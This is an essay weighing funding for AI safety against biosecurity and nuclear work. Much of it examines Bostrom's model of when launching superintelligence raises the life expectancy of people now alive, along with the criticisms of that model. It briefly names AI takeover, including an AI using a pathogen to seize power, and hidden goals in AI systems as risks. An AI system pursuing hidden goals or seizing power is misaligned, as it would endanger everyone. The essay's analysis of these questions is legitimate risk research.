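Foundations give far less to nuclear work. Their grants fell from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021, according to the forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues in 2025?* The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* page lists $100 million in grants between 2015 and 2020 and a final $30 million for 2021 to 2023, before the foundation left the field. Toma (2022) expected its exit to leave a gap of about $5 million a year after allowing for new donors, and thought nuclear security would still be badly neglected if that gap were filled.

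Applied to these figures, the logarithmic rule overstates the value of nuclear work. Our example had about 250 million expected deaths from nuclear war and 800 million from AI, but AI now gets more than 60 times as much philanthropic money as nuclear work did in 2021. Under the rule, the next dollar for nuclear work would prevent about 20 times as many deaths as the next dollar for AI. That estimate is too high because governments spend far more than foundations on nuclear security, and a few leaders decide whether to go to war. When a foundation leaves, total spending may barely change. But independent experts who advise governments on arms control rely on philanthropy, so a few million dollars could still matter a great deal to them.

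Biosecurity can look either well funded or neglected, depending on which pandemics we have in mind. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that the US government expected to spend almost $13 billion on health security in 2017, many times what philanthropists give to AI safety today, though little of it is likely to help against the most extreme threats.

### Should people move from AI to biosecurity?

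In October 2025 Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team, argued that many people should switch from AI safety to biosecurity, even though she put existential risk at 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology. She thought biosecurity was much more neglected and had plenty of straightforward work that could "take a big bite out of the problem", such as detecting pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and developing better ways to sterilise air and surfaces.

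Her advice was for generalists, who are good at running organisations, research or writing but don't specialise in machine learning. She thought the move would especially suit engineers and scientists, as well as anyone frustrated by how hard it is to tell whether AI work is helping, since someone who builds a better mask can test whether it works.

Someone asked in reply whether the 1–3% included pandemics that people start with AI's help. Cotra said the number came from a colleague, but she believed it included misuse and accidents and left out an AI using a pathogen to seize power. Biosecurity would also help against that kind of takeover, so her comparison slightly favours AI safety.

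The same person objected that AI work could also improve the long-run future or prevent a small group from seizing power. Cotra agreed these were good reasons for people who cared about them and had the right skills, but said most generalists in the field worked on AI takeover and ordinary misuse. Much of the objection does not apply when counting only deaths among people alive today.

A different commenter saw little evidence that biology could cause an existential catastrophe. The reply gave the example of mirror life, bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. Immune systems might fail to recognise them. If the commenter is right, biosecurity loses much of its value to a longtermist, but less for people alive today, because they also benefit from preventing smaller pandemics.

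Cotra gave no cost estimates, but we can test the argument with the logarithmic rule. In the middle of her ranges, AI is 12.5 times as risky as biology. Coefficient Giving spent 5.4 times as much on AI as on biosecurity in 2025. If doubling the budget removes the same share of the risk in both fields, the next dollar still does about 2.3 times as much good in AI. If we also count the pandemics in our example that kill a billion people, AI's advantage falls to about 1.4 times. So for biosecurity to come first, it must be easier as well as more neglected: doubling the budget must remove a share of the pandemic risk at least 1.5 times as large as the share of the AI risk it would remove. That seems plausible for masks and air sterilisation, and Cotra believes it.

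Cotra was also writing about careers, but people and money may not be equally scarce. Coefficient Giving says that it is mainly short of staff time, and that both fields have more promising projects than people to work on them. A mechanical engineer who could design a cheap, reusable mask might be hard to replace in biosecurity but have little to add in AI safety. Cotra's advice could therefore suit that engineer but not a donor.

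## What if advanced AI could greatly lengthen the lives of people now alive?

If only people alive today count, we also have to count what they could gain from AI, which we have so far treated only as something that might kill them. Most of them will die of disease or old age within a few decades, and an AI far more capable than any scientist might find ways to prevent that. Delaying such an AI by a year to make it safer could save lives, but people could also die during that year whom the AI would have saved.

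The philosopher Nick Bostrom is best known for arguing that future generations matter enormously, but he sets them aside in his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. The patient might die during the operation but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, so never building superintelligence isn't safe for people alive today either.

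### How much risk would a longer life justify?

Bostrom assumes that the average person would live another 40 years without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that new medicine would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

Suppose developers must launch superintelligence now or never, and there is a chance *x* that it immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

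(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. At exactly 97%, the average person can expect 42 more years, two more than if nobody launched it. If success adds only 20 years, so that people live another 60 instead of 40, the threshold falls to 33%. It rises to 67% if all 60 years are also twice as good as life today.

Charles Jones, whose spending model we discussed earlier, reached a related result in a 2024 paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, which Bostrom summarises in a footnote. In its model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best time to stop depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If the AI also lowers mortality, the planner can accept a much larger total risk. More income is a poor reward for risking death if you are already rich, but a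 longer life directly offsets the years you might lose.

### How long is it worth waiting?

Developers could also wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's model, people keep dying of ordinary causes during the wait, and safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining AI risk each year. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (2.5%, or one in 40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (0.07%), and *r* is the speed of safety progress. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the formula gives 18.6%. A risk that starts at 20% falls to that level in about eight months.

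We can check this without the formula. A year's wait would cut the risk from 20% to 18%, which raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of one fortieth. But one fortieth of the population would die during that year, so the gain and the loss are almost equal.

Faster safety progress doesn't always justify a longer wait. With a 20% risk, it is best to launch at once if safety work removes only 1% of the risk a year, because waiting achieves so little. At 50% a year, the best wait is 2.6 years. At 99% a year, it is under ten months, because the work is soon done.

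Bostrom then changes how people value the extra years, keeping the 20% risk and the 10% rate of progress. Discounting future years at 3% lengthens the best delay from eight months to 2.6 years, because the distant centuries people could gain now count for little. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching immediately is best. Finally, Bostrom assumes that each extra year is worth somewhat less than the one before, so doubling a life makes it about 1.7 times as valuable. People then have less reason to risk the years they already have, and the best delay is 1.1 years.

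The most useful time to wait may be just before the launch, when researchers can study the finished system. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after the system is ready, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years. By our calculation, that pause cuts the risk to about 10.5%, and another year would remove only about half a percentage point. The strategy is to build the system quickly and then take time before launching it, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly run pause could push the work into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban.

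### Why the delays are probably too short

A 2.5% death rate among 8 billion people would mean 200 million deaths a year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8%. The model overestimates deaths because it gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, when most people who can expect to live another 40 years are unlikely to die soon.

With a death rate of 0.8%, the best time to launch under the formula is when the risk has fallen to about 6%, which takes almost 11 years instead of eight months. In practice, the best date would be slightly sooner because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. Discounting at 3% and assuming that life becomes twice as good shortens the delay to a little over two years, compared with Bostrom's figure of zero for the same case.

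The interests of people alive today also differ. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so that person loses almost nothing by waiting a few years. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, someone with a 10% annual chance of dying would do best with an immediate launch at any risk below about 48%. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore shorten the delay.

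### What this does to the ranking

Bostrom doesn't compare AI safety with pandemic prevention, so the inferences here are ours. The comparison depends on whether safety work delays AI. A moratorium works by delaying the launch, but finding better ways to train a system, or to detect hidden goals in it, may make the launch safer without delaying it.

Suppose developers are about to launch superintelligence, with a 10% chance that it kills everyone. Three measures are available:

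- Safety research cuts the risk to 9% without delaying the launch.
- A one-year delay cuts the risk to 9%.
- Pandemic prevention removes a 1% chance that a pathogen kills everyone just before the launch.

The table shows how many life-years each measure would gain for 8 billion people, first if AI does not change how long they live and then if success gives them another 1,400 years. We used the actual number of ordinary deaths, 62 million a year.

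| Measure | Life-years gained if people have 40 years left | Life-years gained if success brings 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research without delay | 3.2 billion | 112 billion |
| The same cut in risk through a one-year delay | 3.9 billion | 41 billion |
| Pandemic prevention before the launch | 2.9 billion | 101 billion |

Safety research and pandemic prevention both become 35 times as valuable, so longer lives give the research no extra advantage. Someone who dies in the pandemic loses a 90% chance of another 1,400 years, or 1,260 years on average, so the pandemic measure is worth 90% as much as the research in both columns. The research has this small advantage because AI might go badly. If the chance of that were 50%, saving someone from a pandemic would be worth half as much as saving them from AI, because AI would kill them anyway half the time.

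The delay drops from first place to last. With ordinary lifespans, it causes no extra deaths and gives everyone another year before they face the danger. With 1,400-year lives, it still prevents 80 million expected deaths from AI, but 62 million people die of ordinary causes during the wait, nearly all of whom would otherwise have lived for centuries. In this example, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. With Bostrom's higher death rate, the cut would have to be 2.2 points.

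If AI could greatly lengthen lives, the case for putting AI safety first depends on what kind of safety work the money buys. If Gans is right that slowing AI down is the only known method, AI safety could rank below pandemic prevention even if the two would remove equally large risks. Many projects are hard to classify as either slowing AI down or not. A good safety test might show that a system is ready sooner than its developers thought, or that they need to wait. In Bostrom's model of testing, the best policy is to launch quickly after repeated passes and hold back after repeated failures.

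The same reasoning applies to preventing any death before the launch. A child saved by a malaria net this year might also live to benefit from the new medicine, so the prospect of longer lives doesn't strengthen the case for AI safety or pandemic work relative to global health. It does strengthen the case for preventing diseases that mainly kill old people, such as COVID-19, because an 80-year-old who survives until a successful launch could gain as much as a child.

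Pandemic work that would save lives only after the launch loses most of its value. Bostrom suggests that superintelligence could help counter new bioweapons and avoid wars. If it arrived in 15 years and ended both dangers, only about 51 million of the 340 million expected pandemic deaths in our earlier example would come before it. AI's lead over pandemics would grow from 2.4:1 to almost 16:1, before allowing for ageing. That probably overstates the change, because AI could make pandemics more likely in the years before the launch.

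Preventing pandemics also makes it safer to delay advanced AI. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that a big nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could be devastating for people alive today even if humanity recovered. He thought that if people were safe from such dangers and from ordinary causes of death, counting only people alive today would favour a much slower and more cautious approach to AI. Someone who wants a long pause therefore has another reason to fund work on preventing pandemics and nuclear war.

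### How much depends on 1,400 years?

Nobody has shown that superintelligence could stop people ageing, or how soon everyone would benefit if it did. Bostrom said in the discussion that he had picked 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even if the risk is high. The next table shows how the threshold for launching now rather than never changes with other assumptions. We calculated all but the first two rows.

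| What a successful launch brings | Risk of death at which launching stops raising life expectancy |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years for everyone | 97% |
| 60 years for everyone | 33% |
| A 10% chance of 1,400 years for everyone, otherwise 40 | 77% |
| A 1% chance of 1,400 years for everyone, otherwise 40 | 25% |
| 1,400 years for everyone, with future years discounted at 3% | 44% |
| 1,400 years for everyone, with future years discounted at 7% | 26% |
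| 1,400 years for 3,000 people, 40 for everyone else | About 0.001% |

Doubt about whether advanced AI could greatly lengthen lives lowers the acceptable risk of building it less than we might expect. The possible gain is so large that even a 1% chance of such long lives could justify a 25% risk of killing everyone. Anyone who distrusts longtermist arguments because they rest on small chances of enormous gains should be just as wary of this argument.

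The last row comes from a commenter who asked why everyone would get the treatment. If only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires got it, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. Other commenters worried that AI could leave people alive but in permanent servitude, an outcome worse than death, which the model doesn't include.

Medicine might also lengthen lives without superintelligence, which Bostrom says would make a long delay in launching it much more attractive. For example, if people expected age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years might make sense because most people alive today would live to see the launch. One commenter objected that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates the chance of such a breakthrough. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence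 might speed it up. This is a reason to expect the breakthrough late, but the main results still don't account for its probability.

### What else people care about

In an early comment on the paper, Jan Kulveit objected that people want things that a count of their own healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom agreed that people want these things. He thought concern for children would favour a later launch and concern for parents an earlier one, and he left the wish for humanity to survive to possible future work.

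Even a modest concern for future generations makes the best delay much longer. Another commenter reran the model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. With a 20% initial risk and 10% safety progress a year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect to live 1,008 more years, down from 1,120. By our calculation, the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%.

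In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström also criticises the exclusive focus on people alive today and on their well-being rather than their preferences. He thinks most people would refuse outright to risk everyone's death for a chance to live to 1,000. He argues that developers should have informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population before launching superintelligence, and he finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom never mentions consent.

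Häggström also accuses Bostrom of giving readers the impression that they should hurry, while leaving himself room to say, if anyone objects, that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström fears that policymakers will take the numbers literally. Bostrom's paper does state that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but it also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without qualification, and the analogy is appropriate only if we leave future generations out.

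Bostrom answered similar criticisms in the discussion. He said he wouldn't endorse this view as the whole of morality, but it might be part of a more complex position and so was worth examining separately. On consent, he replied that a patient normally makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the risks. He accepted that people might quote the paper misleadingly. The reply about surgery doesn't fully answer Häggström, because a patient can refuse an operation, whereas someone who objects to superintelligence would face the risk anyway.

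### Killing most people to benefit a few

In another footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in the model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter used this to construct a disturbing case, in which a launch would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each. Average remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. It would rise by the same amount if the launch had a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone another 1,400 years, so the simplest model favours both launches.

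The commenter thought almost everyone would find the first launch horrifying. But anyone who cares at all about humanity's survival should find the second even worse, because the first would leave survivors who could rebuild.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not when it is acceptable, and that later versions include more considerations. He added that deliberately killing a random group of people may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance beforehand. These are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but the equations include none of them. The models can therefore show how much life people stand to gain or lose, but whether anyone may impose the gamble on them needs a separate argument.

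### What a government would count

Bostrom argued in the discussion that governments act more as if they care about existing citizens than about everyone who might ever live. A critic replied that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. The critic added that any politician would be appalled if everyone became infertile, even if people alive today lived happily. Both can be right, because governments give future people some weight but much less than longtermists do.

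Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would count little or none of the extra benefit of 1,400-year lives. The value of a statistical life is the same whether a person has 40 years left or 1,400. An agency that counts life-years instead would discount future years. At a 3% discount rate, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today, compared with 18 for the 40 years people expect now. Longer lives would then make AI safety work that doesn't delay AI 1.8 times as valuable, instead of 35 times. At 7%, they would make it only 1.3 times as valuable.

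An agency would also need evidence that AI could prevent deaths from ageing before counting that as a benefit. If it counted the deaths AI might cause but not those AI might prevent, the only apparent losses from a delay would be money and economic growth. A government could therefore reasonably support a much longer pause than Bostrom does, even if both counted only people alive today.
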